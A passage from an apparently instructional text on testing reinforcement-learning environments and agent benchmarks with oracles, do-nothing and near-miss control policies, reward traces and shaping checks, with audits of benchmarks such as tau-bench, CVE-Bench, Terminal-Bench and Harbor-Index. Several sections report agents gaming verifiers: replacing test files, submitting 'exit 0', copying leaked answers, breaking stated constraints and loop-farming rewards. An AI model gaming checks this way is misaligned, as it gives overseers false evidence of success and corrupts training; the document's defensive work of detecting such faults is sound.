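Sticky actions have the same effect on an oracle that follows a fixed list. If each walk in the key-and-door grid is a straight line, the twelve-action solution changes action four times: to pick up the key, to walk on, to open the door and to walk on again. A delay at any of these changes ruins the rest of the list, so the list works only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the time. An oracle that checks the state before each action can try the action again.

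An environment can also add randomness by starting each game with a random number of steps in which the player does nothing. But *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that the rest of the game is still deterministic, so an agent can still rely on timing that no person could reproduce. OpenAI Gym instead repeated each action for three, four or five frames with equal probability, as *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) describes. Sticky actions have no upper limit on repeats, but the agent can change its choice while it waits. In Q\*bert, where one wrong jump loses a life, an agent can cancel a dangerous move before reaching the edge.

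*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training agents, turns sticky actions on by default. In its experiments, sticky actions usually lowered scores but didn't change which of two algorithms did better. But they don't prepare an agent for every kind of randomness. When Barsainyan and colleagues added random events to Breakout, scores fell to 15% of the baseline.

The replay test works with sticky actions as long as the seed controls when an action sticks. The developer can fix the seed for replays and use new seeds for training. Gymnasium's checker warns authors against setting a default seed in `reset`, because the environment would then be deterministic every time unless the user chose another seed.

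### Comparing policies under the same luck

Random outcomes also make it harder to compare an agent with an oracle, because one may simply be luckier. Giving both the same random events reduces this problem. With M pairs of episodes, the variance of the average difference in return is

(Var(G₁) + Var(G₂) − 2 Cov(G₁, G₂)) / M,

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two policies. The covariance is positive if both tend to do well in the same episodes.

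Suppose each policy's return has a standard deviation of 0.2, and running both policies with the same random events gives their returns a correlation of 0.9. Over 100 pairs of episodes, the standard error of the difference in mean return is 0.009, against 0.028 for independent episodes. A true difference of 0.03 would be hard to distinguish from chance with independent episodes but fairly clear with shared events.

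Two runs with the same seed don't always have the same random events. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, using simulations of epidemics. An ordinary random generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers, and each draw takes the next one. If one of two simulations gives people a placebo vaccine and makes an extra random draw for each of them, every later event gets a different number than it does in the other simulation, even though the placebo does nothing.

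The same can happen when an agent hits a wall and the environment draws a random number to decide how far it bounces. From then on, the agent and the oracle slip at different times even though they share a seed. Their separate averages are still valid, but the comparison loses some or all of the benefit of pairing.

Buffalo and colleagues solve this by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event. For example, the number that determines whether the player slips at step 7 could come from (42, "slip", 7), where 42 is the seed. An extra draw for a bounce then has no effect on later slips. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) similarly gives each simulated person a separate random number for each decision at each time step.

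A developer can test whether random events depend on the order of random draws by adding one draw whose result the environment never uses, then replaying the same actions. If the outcomes change, the events depend on that order.

If the random events are simple, the developer can generate them all before comparing policies. Ouerdane and colleagues evaluate every policy on the same prepared schedule of starting states and noise. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling the paired episodes, which keeps together the results of policies that faced the same conditions.

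## Finding reward errors and shortcuts

A reward can be the same on every replay and still be wrong. The code may omit a reward, reward the wrong event, or repeatedly reward something that should count once. Running the oracle reveals some of these errors because its author knows what reward each action should receive. To find the rest, the developer has to run policies that do the task badly or not at all.

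*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the environment and the reward separately before training. If the reward leaks future information, even a broken environment can produce an excellent learning curve.

### Reading the reward trace

A reward trace lists the reward for each action in an episode. The author should write down the expected trace before running the oracle. For the key-and-door grid, it is 0.1 at action 4, 0.2 at action 8, 0.7 at action 12 and 0 everywhere else. Here is how five faults would change it:

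| Fault | Action 4 | Action 8 | Action 12 | Return | How the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Terminated at action 12 |
| The door reward is missing | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Terminated at action 12 |
| The key reward has the wrong sign | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Terminated at action 12 |
| Opening the door ends the episode | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 | Terminated at action 8 |
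| The test for reaching the goal never fires | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | Truncated at action 30 |
| The key and door rewards are swapped | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Terminated at action 12 |

A missing reward lowers the return by the size of that reward, and a wrong sign lowers it by twice as much. A return of 0.8 could therefore mean that the door reward is missing or that the key reward is negative, and the developer needs the trace to tell which. For a return of 0.3, the developer also needs to know when and how the episode ended. Swapping the key and door rewards leaves the return at 1.0, so a developer who compares only totals would miss the error.

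If the goal reward is missing, the developer should look at the state after action 12. If the agent is on the goal cell, the success test is wrong. If it isn't, the fault is in the oracle or the move action. Success tests for robots often fail because they are too strict. For example, a requirement that the gripper be exactly 0 mm from its target will almost never be met.

The oracle can also score too high. Suppose the designer means to subtract 0.01 per action but adds it instead. The oracle then returns 1.12 instead of 0.88. The error rewards delay, and an agent that does nothing for 30 actions receives 0.30. When an action can trigger several rewards, the code should log each one by name, because two errors may cancel out in a single total.

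### A loop the oracle never tries

Now suppose the grid gives a reward of 0.1 every time the agent picks up the key. The oracle picks it up once, so its return is still 1.0 and its trace matches the expected trace at every action.

An agent could pick up the key at action 4, drop it at action 5, and repeat this until time runs out. It would pick up the key 14 times and earn 1.4 without opening the door. It could earn 1.9 by using the 18 spare actions for nine extra cycles and then finishing the task, with 0.9 coming from the extra pickups and 1.0 from the normal route.

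Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.99, the endless loop returns about 1.20, compared with 0.91 for the oracle. A longer time limit makes it worse. With 300 actions, looping until the limit earns 14.9, while looping and then completing the task earns 15.4, only about 3% more. A developer who raises the limit because some instances need more time should check for loops again.

In a grid this small, backward induction would expose the error by giving a maximum of 1.9 instead of the 1.0 the designer expected. In a larger environment, the developer can write a policy that loops on purpose. For each reward, the developer works out how an agent could undo the event that triggered it, such as by dropping the key, closing the door, or deleting a newly created record. The policy then triggers the reward, undoes the event, and triggers the reward again.

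A search can find loops that the author didn't think of:

1. Run the oracle and save the state before each action.
2. From each saved state, try every short sequence of actions.
3. Log which reward rules pay, including any payments the oracle had already collected.
4. Report any rule that pays more often than the designer intended.

If the grid has seven actions, there are 49 sequences of two actions, and trying all of them from the 12 saved states takes 588 short runs. In one of these runs, the agent drops the key just after the oracle has picked it up, then picks it up again. A second reward for the key is enough to reveal the fault, so the search doesn't have to find the full 1.9 strategy. Four-action sequences would take 28,812 runs, so the search may still miss a long loop.

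The same count of rewards is useful in other runs. If the code raises an error whenever a one-time reward is given twice, even a random policy may expose the loop by accident.

A language model can also help search for loopholes. PromptPO, described earlier, shows the model the reward code, which this search requires. If a policy's return exceeds the designer's figure for the maximum, either the code or the figure is wrong.

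### Making loops unprofitable

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, which is called reward shaping. In an early example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to collect them forever by riding in a loop. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based.

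A potential-based reward has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The designer chooses the potential Φ, a number for each state that is usually higher in states closer to success. Moving from s to s′ earns the discounted new potential minus the old one. Over an episode of T actions, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum depends only on the first state, the last state and the episode's length. With γ = 1, the sum is 0 for any loop that returns to its starting state.

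*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the theorem and its conditions. In a continuing task with discounted rewards, shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other extra reward that depends only on the transition does so without further assumptions about the environment.

The grid's rewards almost have this form already. Suppose the real task reward is 1.0 for reaching the goal, and γ = 1. Let Φ be 0 at the start, 0.1 while the agent holds the key, 0.3 once the door is open, and 0 after the episode ends. Then:

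- Picking up the key earns 0.1.
- Dropping it before opening the door earns −0.1.
- Opening the door earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.
- Reaching the goal earns 1.0 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The oracle's trace is unchanged. The only new reward on these four lines is the −0.1 for dropping the key, which cancels the net reward from the loop.

A flag that records the first pickup would also stop the loop, but unlike the potential, it would have to be added to the agent's observations to indicate whether the reward is still available.

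#### How an episode ends

The potential must be 0 in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential added by the previous one, but no transition follows the final state to do this. Any potential left over would bias the return.

Time limits cause the same difficulty. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the shaped return then depends on the state in which the agent runs out of time. The policy affects that state, so the best policy for the shaped reward may not be the best for the task.

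For example, suppose thin ice lies between the open door and the goal. An agent at the door crosses safely with probability p. If it falls through, the episode ends with no task reward. Waiting never succeeds, so crossing is better for any p above 0. With the potential above, crossing earns p × 0.7 + (1 − p) × (−0.3) = p − 0.3 on average. Waiting until time runs out earns 0, because the agent keeps the potential it has already collected. If p is 0.2, crossing earns −0.1 on average, so the agent gets more shaped reward by waiting.

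The designer can fix this by setting the potential to 0 when time runs out as well. Waiting then loses 0.3, and crossing is better again.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes a drawback of this correction. If the only task reward is for reaching the goal, every episode that fails to reach it has the same return. In the grid, an agent that opens the door and stops earns 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0, the same as one that never moves. The paper's method gives up the guarantee of an identical policy in order to learn faster.

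A developer can test the shaping code by adding up the discounted shaping rewards in a recorded episode and comparing the total with γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The check works for any policy, including a random one, but the sum must use the same discount as the shaping formula. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.99, standing still at a distance of 10 earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per action. Without discounting, the total would grow with every action and standing still would look like a way to collect unlimited reward, although the discounted sum still matches the formula.

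Passing this test shows that the shaping is harmless, but the task reward may still be wrong. If the agent can collect the goal reward repeatedly, no choice of potential will remove that loop.

### Control policies and their expected scores

The table shows the correct returns for the oracle and five control policies on the grid with its original rewards, and how two faults would change those returns.

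| Policy | Correct environment | Key pays every time | Door is never locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random actions | Usually near 0 | Sometimes higher | Sometimes higher |
| Partial completion: opens the door, then stops | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Near miss: skips the key but otherwise follows the route | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Suspected shortcut: picks up and drops the key | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

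A policy that does nothing shows whether the starting state already earns reward. It is the easiest policy to write and takes little compute to run on every instance. A random policy has no single expected score, so the developer should record the highest return as well as the average. One surprisingly good episode can point to a shortcut that barely affects the average.

A policy that completes only part of the task should receive exactly the rewards for the steps it completes, or 0 if the verifier rewards only complete success. The developer can usually make this policy by stopping the oracle early.

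A near miss breaks one rule and gets everything else right. If the instruction has five rules, the developer needs at least five near misses, one for each. A policy that breaks two rules is less informative because the verifier may reject it for one and never check the other.

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause by running a SLEEP command, then measures the delay. The original verifier only looked for a SLEEP clause in the database log, so agents could pass with a query that contained SLEEP but never ran it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated performance by 32.5%. A near-miss policy that wrote the command without executing it would have exposed the error.

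When the correct reward for every possible output is known, the developer can test the verifier on far more than a handful of near misses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies programs that make a decision from a set of facts, with 124,416 possible combinations of those facts. Before any training, an audit compares the verifier's rewards with the correct rewards from an exact oracle on a grid of probes, and records the size and sign of the verifier's error. The paper proposes that the size and sign predict the behaviour training will produce. The sign matters because training steers the policy towards outputs that the verifier rewards too highly, and even a few of these may affect the result.

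The pattern of scores narrows down the cause:

| Oracle | Control policies | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | Doing nothing also passes | The task starts complete, or the correct outcome leaves everything unchanged |
| Full reward | One fixed answer passes everywhere | A broken reference program, or tests that all have the same answer |
| Full reward | A near miss passes | The verifier doesn't check that rule |
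| Full reward | A loop scores more than the oracle | A payment can repeat |
| Less than full reward | Partial completion scores the same as the oracle | A later payment is missing, or the oracle stops early |
| 0 | Everything else scores 0 | A verifier that crashes or reads the wrong file, a success test that never fires, or a faulty oracle |
| 0 | A near miss passes | The verifier and the oracle use different versions of the rule |

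If a near miss passes and the oracle fails, the developer should reread the instruction. A correct oracle and a "10 or fewer" near miss would produce this pattern in the earlier stock example.

The controls mostly detect wrong behaviour that passes, so the developer also needs a second oracle that solves the task in a different way to find correct behaviour that fails. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* describes a text-processing task in which an agent's output matched the expected files exactly, but the agent received a reward of 0. A test had searched its source code for the text `is_alphabetic`, and the agent had used `is_ascii_alphabetic`. The instruction didn't ask for either function, and an oracle that happened to use `is_alphabetic` would have passed without revealing the error.

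### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers tests for language-model agents and starts from two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means a positive score indicates success.

An oracle tests only whether an agent with the required ability succeeds and whether the verifier accepts a correct outcome. Control policies are used to check that an agent without the ability fails and that the verifier rejects a wrong outcome.

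The checklist recommends using an automatic oracle solver to help show that a task is set up correctly, and looking for odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. The checklist also recommends that developers report the scores of trivial agents.

When Zhu and colleagues checked CVE-Bench for an oracle solver, they ran several rounds of mock attacks and noticed that agents always passed one of them. The agent was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but it could contact the server directly because they shared an internal network. Blocking that route lowered agents' success rates by 10%.

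#### Ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

The detailed assessments credit six of the ten with an oracle solver or something equivalent, such as a reference solution. Four of those six still overestimated agents' performance:

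- In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing.
- In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could replace the test files and score 100% without completing any work.
- KernelBench varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts, which inflated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix software bugs, accepted some patches that left the bug in place because its tests missed important cases.

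Only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, reported a result that the researchers counted as a trivial agent. That was a search engine.

#### Doing nothing in τ-bench

In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent has to follow the airline's rules and use tools to change bookings in a database. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. The verifier compares the final database with the expected one and sometimes checks the reply for required text, but these refusal tasks don't require any. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

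These tasks make up 38% of the airline set, and an agent that does nothing scores 38% on that set. A much more capable agent, based on GPT-4o, scored 35%. On the retail set, the do-nothing agent scores 6%. An agent that prints all the data it can reach scores slightly higher, with 40% on the airline set and 9.6% on the retail set, because some other tasks only require a short piece of text to appear somewhere in the reply.

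τ-bench had a reference solution for its tasks. On these requests, a correct solution leaves the database in the same state as doing nothing, so no number of successful oracle runs would have revealed the problem.

A developer could require the agent to look up the booking and give the right reason for refusing. Another remedy is to pair each forbidden request with an almost identical one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always did nothing or always granted the request would then fail every pair.

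### The broken version checker

The terminal task with the faulty version checker, described earlier, shows why a fixed answer makes a good control. The agent had to study a program called `legacy_resolver` and write a replacement in Bash, a command-line language. The original program was supposed to decide whether a software version met a condition, which could contain parentheses, "and" or "or".

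The agent used the program to check whether version 0.9.0 was at least 1.0.0, whether 1.9.0 was above 2.0.0, and whether 2.0.0 equalled 1.0.0. The program returned exit code 0, which means success, every time. The agent concluded that the program was broken and wrote a replacement that amounted to `exit 0`. The verifier compared the replacement with the original, found that they agreed, and gave full reward.

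The original program would also have earned full reward if the developer had used it as the oracle. A control that only ran `exit 0` would have exposed the fault in seconds. Running the original program on a few versions whose correct order is obvious would also have exposed it.

A faulty reference can also cause correct work to go unrewarded. In another task from the same collection, a program had to find the latest video frame at or before a given time. The reference used binary search, which requires a sorted list, on frames that were out of order. For the time 2.6755, it returned 97 instead of the correct answer, 120. An agent that first sorted the frames got the right answer but received no reward.

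#### How common the problem is

These tasks come from TMax, a collection of more than 14,000 generated terminal environments. GPT-5.4 read each task's instruction, verifier and set-up files and looked for defects without running the environment. It also assessed two similar collections:

| Collection | No defect found | Verifier too weak |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
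| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% |

A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed 120 of the TMax tasks without seeing the first model's labels. It found defects in 94 of the 105 tasks that the first model had labelled defective, but judged only 6 of the 15 labelled sound to be sound. The true share of sound tasks may be lower than the table suggests, although 15 is a small sample and either model could be wrong.

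Weak verifiers often check the final output but not whether the agent produced it as instructed. One task required a C++ program that found the fastest route between two data centres, and the instructions forbade a separate Python solution. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent calculated the answer in Python. The verifier checked that there was an executable C++ file and a correct answer, and gave full reward without running the file. A near-miss submission with an empty C++ program and a correct answer would also have passed.

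Another common shortcut is to read the answer. One agent had to recover a news ticker from a video, but its attempt scored 0.368 for similarity to the correct text, below the required 0.85. It had already found the correct text in a file, so it copied that and passed. A control policy can search every file available to the agent for the expected answer. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) list the reward hacks from an audit of their training environments, including leaked references and constant answers that earn a score.

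*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* first removed the tasks that GPT-5.4 flagged as defective, then gave the model two attempts at each remaining task and dropped those it failed both times. This is a useful check that the tasks can be solved, but a successful attempt could have used a shortcut that the first filter missed, so someone should inspect a sample of the successes as well as the failures.

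### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

In simulated robotics, the reward usually depends on distances and positions at every step, so an agent can earn a high total reward without completing the task. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) describes how this happened with Meta-World's first reward functions, which it calls V1.

The designers began with a reward for picking up an object and placing it at a goal. The reward guided the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any walls, move above the goal, and descend again. They adapted it to other tasks by removing the steps those tasks didn't need. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others, optimising the reward never led to a high success rate.

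A scripted policy can complete a task and collect a high return even if another policy would earn more by failing. The developer should record the return and whether the task succeeded, then look for any failed episode that earned as much as a successful one. Near misses, such as holding an object just beside its target, are a good place to start.

The designers wrote a new set of rewards, V2, with four aims:

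- The learning algorithm PPO should reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps.
- The reward should require as few particular movements as possible beyond those needed for success.
- Rewards for different tasks should have similar sizes.
- The reward should depend on the current state, with no hidden memory of earlier steps.

V2 expresses each task as a set of conditions, such as the gripper being around the object. Each condition gets a value above 0 and up to 1, depending on how nearly it holds. When two conditions a and b must both hold, V2 combines them with the Hamacher product:

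ab / (a + b − ab).

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the result is 0.2, so a condition that is already satisfied no longer affects the reward. If both are 0.5, the result is about 0.33. The designers multiplied the final value by 10, which improved PPO's performance.

PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Unlike an oracle run, training searches for behaviour that earns more reward, so a high success rate shows that following the reward can lead to the intended result. Another algorithm might still find a shortcut in the reward. Where PPO falls short, either the reward or the algorithm could be responsible.

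A reward that works well can become faulty if a developer changes when episodes end. Suppose an arm earns 8 per step while holding an object just short of its target, and 10 per step once the object is there. If the episode continues after success, finishing earns more than hovering. If the developer makes success end the episode, an agent with 100 steps left can earn 800 by hovering but only 10 by finishing. The oracle would still succeed on every run, but a control that hovers would earn far more.

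#### A change that nobody recorded

At some point V2 replaced V1 in the software without clear documentation, and researchers went on to compare results from the two versions as if they were the same. On ten tasks, McLean and colleagues found that an algorithm called PaCo succeeded 26.2% of the time with V1 and 73.6% with V2. The success rate of another, MOORE, rose from 61.4% to 83.2%. A comparison between one algorithm trained on V1 and another trained on V2 could therefore reflect the difference in rewards more than the difference between the algorithms.

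Comparing a new oracle run with a saved trace would have revealed the change immediately, because the highest reward per step in the pick-and-place task fell from about 1,200 to 10. Developers should store the expected trace with the environment's version number and repeat this comparison after every update. Meta-World now lets users choose either version.

### Checking the order of scores

Some tasks have no exact maximum score, so the developer can't check whether an oracle earns full reward. But the developer may still know which of several solutions should score higher.

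Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* for tasks in which an agent has to train a predictive model. They limit the datasets to 50 to 200 examples so that each attempt runs quickly. For every task, a generator runs several baseline methods of increasing quality and uses their scores as thresholds, s₁ to s_k, where s₁ is the most demanding. It also creates a dummy submission with random predictions, which scores s_sample.

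When a higher score is better, the task must satisfy

s₁ > s₂ > … > s_k and s₁ > s_sample.

When a lower score is better, all the inequalities are reversed. Zhou and colleagues discard any task that fails the check. It detects a metric with the wrong direction, or a supposedly strong baseline that does worse than a weak one.

However, the dummy submission has to score below only the highest threshold. This matters because the agent also earns reward for passing the lower ones. It can earn up to 0.1 for using the required format, 0.3 for producing a valid submission, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for passing the median, bronze, silver and gold thresholds, respectively, for a maximum of 1.0.

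Suppose random predictions are 50% accurate on a difficult task, and the thresholds are 45%, 47%, 49% and 55%. The thresholds are in the right order and the gold threshold is above 50%, so the task passes the check. But random predictions pass the first three thresholds and earn 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. Requiring s_k > s_sample as well would reject this task. In tasks that pass this stricter check, a random but valid submission could earn at most 0.4.

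Small test sets also make the order unreliable. With 40 test examples, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so two baselines a few points apart could easily swap places on another sample. The developer can generate a larger test set to check the thresholds, even if training uses a small one, or require a minimum gap between thresholds.

Zhou and colleagues also compared four language models on 64 of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet won 92.9% of its pairwise comparisons, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 39.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 35.6% and GPT-4o mini with 25.5%. They expected this order, which suggests that the set as a whole measures something related to ability. The result is weak evidence about any one task, because a single reversed metric among the 64 would barely change these percentages. The developer would have to compare a strong and a weak solution on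 each task to find it.

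## Applying the check to tasks for language-model agents

A task for a language-model agent is usually a folder containing a written instruction, a definition of the computer system the agent will work in, a reference solution and a verifier. The oracle is usually a script that runs the reference solution, and the verifier scores the result exactly as it would score an agent's work.

### The parts of a task

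Harbor is a software framework for running such tasks, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done at the command line. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container and a test script. A container is an isolated system with its own files and programs, and an image is the saved copy from which it starts. Here is how a small invented task would look in Harbor's format:

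| Part | File | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | `instruction.md` | "Add up the sales in `sales.csv` and write the total to `report.json`." |
| Container | `environment/Dockerfile` | A Linux system with Python and `sales.csv` |
| Reference solution | `solution/solve.sh` | A script that adds up the column and saves the result under the name `total_usd` |
| Verifier | `tests/test.sh` | A test that reads `total_usd` from the report and compares it with the right total |
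| Limits | `task.toml` | Ten minutes and 2 GB of memory |

To run the oracle, Harbor starts the container and runs `solve.sh` in it. It then copies in the tests and runs them, and the test script writes the reward to a file. An agent's attempt follows the same steps, with the model's commands in place of `solve.sh`. Harbor adds the tests only after the agent has finished so that the agent can't read them. Bercovich (2026) warns in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that the agent can generally access anything the Dockerfile copies into the container.

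The script runs inside the container, so its conditions are closer to the agent's than those of WorkArena's scripts, which bypass the agent's actions. But it still skips the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the container and returns the output. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* compared a text-only harness with harnesses that can display images. Among the tasks that required reading a picture and were solved with only one of the two kinds of harness, 12 were solved with image support and 1 without it. A reference script that writes out the picture's contents would pass with either kind.

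### The oracle and do-nothing runs as gates

Harbor treats the oracle as one more agent, and it has another agent, `nop`, that does nothing. Two commands run both on a folder of tasks:

```
harbor run -p tasks/ -a oracle
harbor run -p tasks/ -a nop
```

A gate is an automatic test that a task must pass before maintainers accept it. The gate here should require every oracle run to receive full reward and every do-nothing run to receive zero. Neither run needs a language model unless the verifier uses one, so the gate takes little compute.

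Harbor's *Adapters (Human Guide)* requires anyone who converts an existing benchmark to Harbor's format to run the oracle and get 100% on every task before submitting the work. A failure can come from a mistake in the conversion, a bug in the original solution, or a broken container or test. Running the same solution in the original benchmark helps to identify the cause, because a solution that also fails there was probably faulty before the conversion. Contributors leave out any task that they can't reliably fix or verify.

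When a benchmark has no reference solutions, the guide lets contributors build them from agents' successful attempts. This saves work, but if an attempt succeeded through a shortcut, the shortcut becomes the reference solution, and every later oracle run will show that it still works. Someone should read each attempt before adopting it.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers can also run the oracle whenever someone proposes a change to a task. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two commands for this. `/oracle` builds the environment and runs the reference solution, and `/audit` has a language model review the instruction and the logs of earlier attempts. The model can propose a repair, but only a maintainer can merge it. Neither command includes a do-nothing run, which maintainers could add with `-a nop`.

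The gate should always start from a fresh container, because an oracle run in the container where the task was built can pass even if the task fails elsewhere. *BenchMeUp* (2026) had an agent build software-engineering tasks and then replayed the agent's scripts in a clean container. In 108 of 198 tasks, a stage that had worked in the agent's own container failed in the clean one. The usual reason was that the build needed a package or file that existed only in the agent's container.

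### What Terminal-Bench's checks missed

Before release, the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, a model-assisted audit and tests for exploits. Within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Terminal-Bench (2026) then released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the tasks. Buchanan and colleagues sort the defects by cause, and a task can have more than one:

| Cause | Tasks | Would an oracle run expose it? |
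|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the tests disagree | 16 | Seldom, because the solution's author knew the tests |
| A package, website or other outside dependency changed after release | 12 | Not at release, but usually later |
| The container or its limits stop correct solutions from running reliably | 8 | Only if the oracle itself runs into the problem |

The release post counts nine tasks with changed dependencies, not 12. The maintainers changed the instruction in 11 tasks, the tests in 11, the reference solution in eight and the container in seven. They changed limits on time, memory or processors in nine.

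The task `query-optimize` had a mismatch of the first type. According to the release post, the instruction specified one SQL dialect and the tests required another. Buchanan and colleagues describe a different mismatch in the same task, in which the verifier required the database file to stay identical byte for byte but the instruction never mentioned this. A reference solution that happened to leave the file unchanged would have passed.

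Mismatches like this had made some tasks look far harder than they were. In `polyglot-c-py`, agents' average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers changed only the tests. Repairs to the instruction and tests of `sam-cell-seg` raised its rate from 0% to 53%. The rate for `overfull-hbox` fell from 53% to 37%, because its verifier had been accepting wrong outputs after a broken build left it without the correct answer. The ranking of the 19 agents tested hardly changed, but individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points.

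#### Resource limits

Contributors had set time and memory limits based on their own usage, and some were too tight. Version 2.1 gives the oracle and verifier at least 1.5 times the time and memory they need. If they take 40 minutes and 6 GB, the task should allow at least 60 minutes and 9 GB. A single successful run that used 5.9 GB under a 6 GB limit would pass an ordinary check, so the log should record peak usage as well as the reward.

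This margin keeps the oracle from timing out, but an agent also needs time to work out what to do. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended in a timeout. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the original time, few attempts timed out except those by the smallest models.

Other developers set time limits based on how long agents take. For Harbor-Index, the developers first ran each task with a 24-hour limit, then allowed roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's time, or three hours if every model failed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely run out of time. In training, such a long limit could keep machines busy with hopeless attempts, so a developer might prefer a shorter one, provided some successful attempts by agents finish well within it.

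### What the Harbor-Index audit found

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) present Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from other benchmarks. They started with 6,627 tasks in Harbor's format and kept the 1,311 that leading agents solved in no more than a third of attempts. A language model narrowed these to 307, which human reviewers then examined. The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

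That proportion doesn't apply to benchmarks in general, because choosing tasks that agents fail also selects broken ones. The difficulty filter kept about 20% of the tasks, so if 5% of the original pool had been impossible, all of those would have passed the filter and made up about a quarter of what remained. Developers who select hard training tasks this way can expect the same concentration of faults.

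Some verifiers required details that the instruction left out. One task from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, required particular labels in a web page's code and a particular format for log messages, so a correct repair could fail. Other verifiers accepted incorrect solutions. In a task from CRUST-Bench, which asks agents to translate C programs into Rust, an agent could pass by writing in a fixed value, because the verifier never checked that the program had computed it. Shi and colleagues also describe the CRUST-Bench verifier rejecting correct translations whose function signatures differed from the reference.

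The table gives the results to expect from the two gates, and a test that would find each fault.

| Fault | Oracle | Do-nothing run | A test that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: unstated labels and log format | Passes | Scores 0 | A solution by someone who has seen only the instruction |
| CRUST-Bench: a fixed value passes | Passes | Scores 0 | A submission that contains the value and no computation |
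| FeatureBench: the container holds a copy of the finished code | Passes | Scores 0 | A script that finds the copy and submits it |
| GAIA2: the simulation never sends events that the verifier waits for | Fails, if it needs the events | Scores 0 | The oracle, run through the whole simulation |

Only the GAIA2 fault should have been caught by the rule that every oracle must pass. In an audit of an earlier version of Harbor-Index, Buchanan and colleagues found that the reference solutions to several GAIA2 tasks failed because a separate grading service ran at the wrong time. The rule therefore needs an automatic check on the final converted task.

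The reviewers repaired the remaining tasks in rounds. A language model read each attempt inside a copy of the task's container and checked whether it had wrongly passed or failed. A person then fixed the task, and the agents tried again. In the finished set, the model judged that only nine of 1,414 attempts (0.6%) had exploited the verifier. That rate is reassuring for a benchmark score, but the share of passes that are exploits is more relevant for training, because training reinforces the attempts that pass. The tasks are so hard that only 134 attempts were genuine successes, so exploits make up about 6% of all passes.

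### Why the author's solution can't show that the instruction is sufficient

In the sales example, the name `total_usd` does not appear in the instruction. The reference solution uses it because its author also wrote the test. An agent that adds up the sales correctly and saves the sum under `total` gets 0, while the oracle passes every time.

For the instruction to be sufficient, a competent person with only the instruction and the container must be able to find a sequence of commands that earns full reward. The author's run can't test this, because the author already knows what the tests require.

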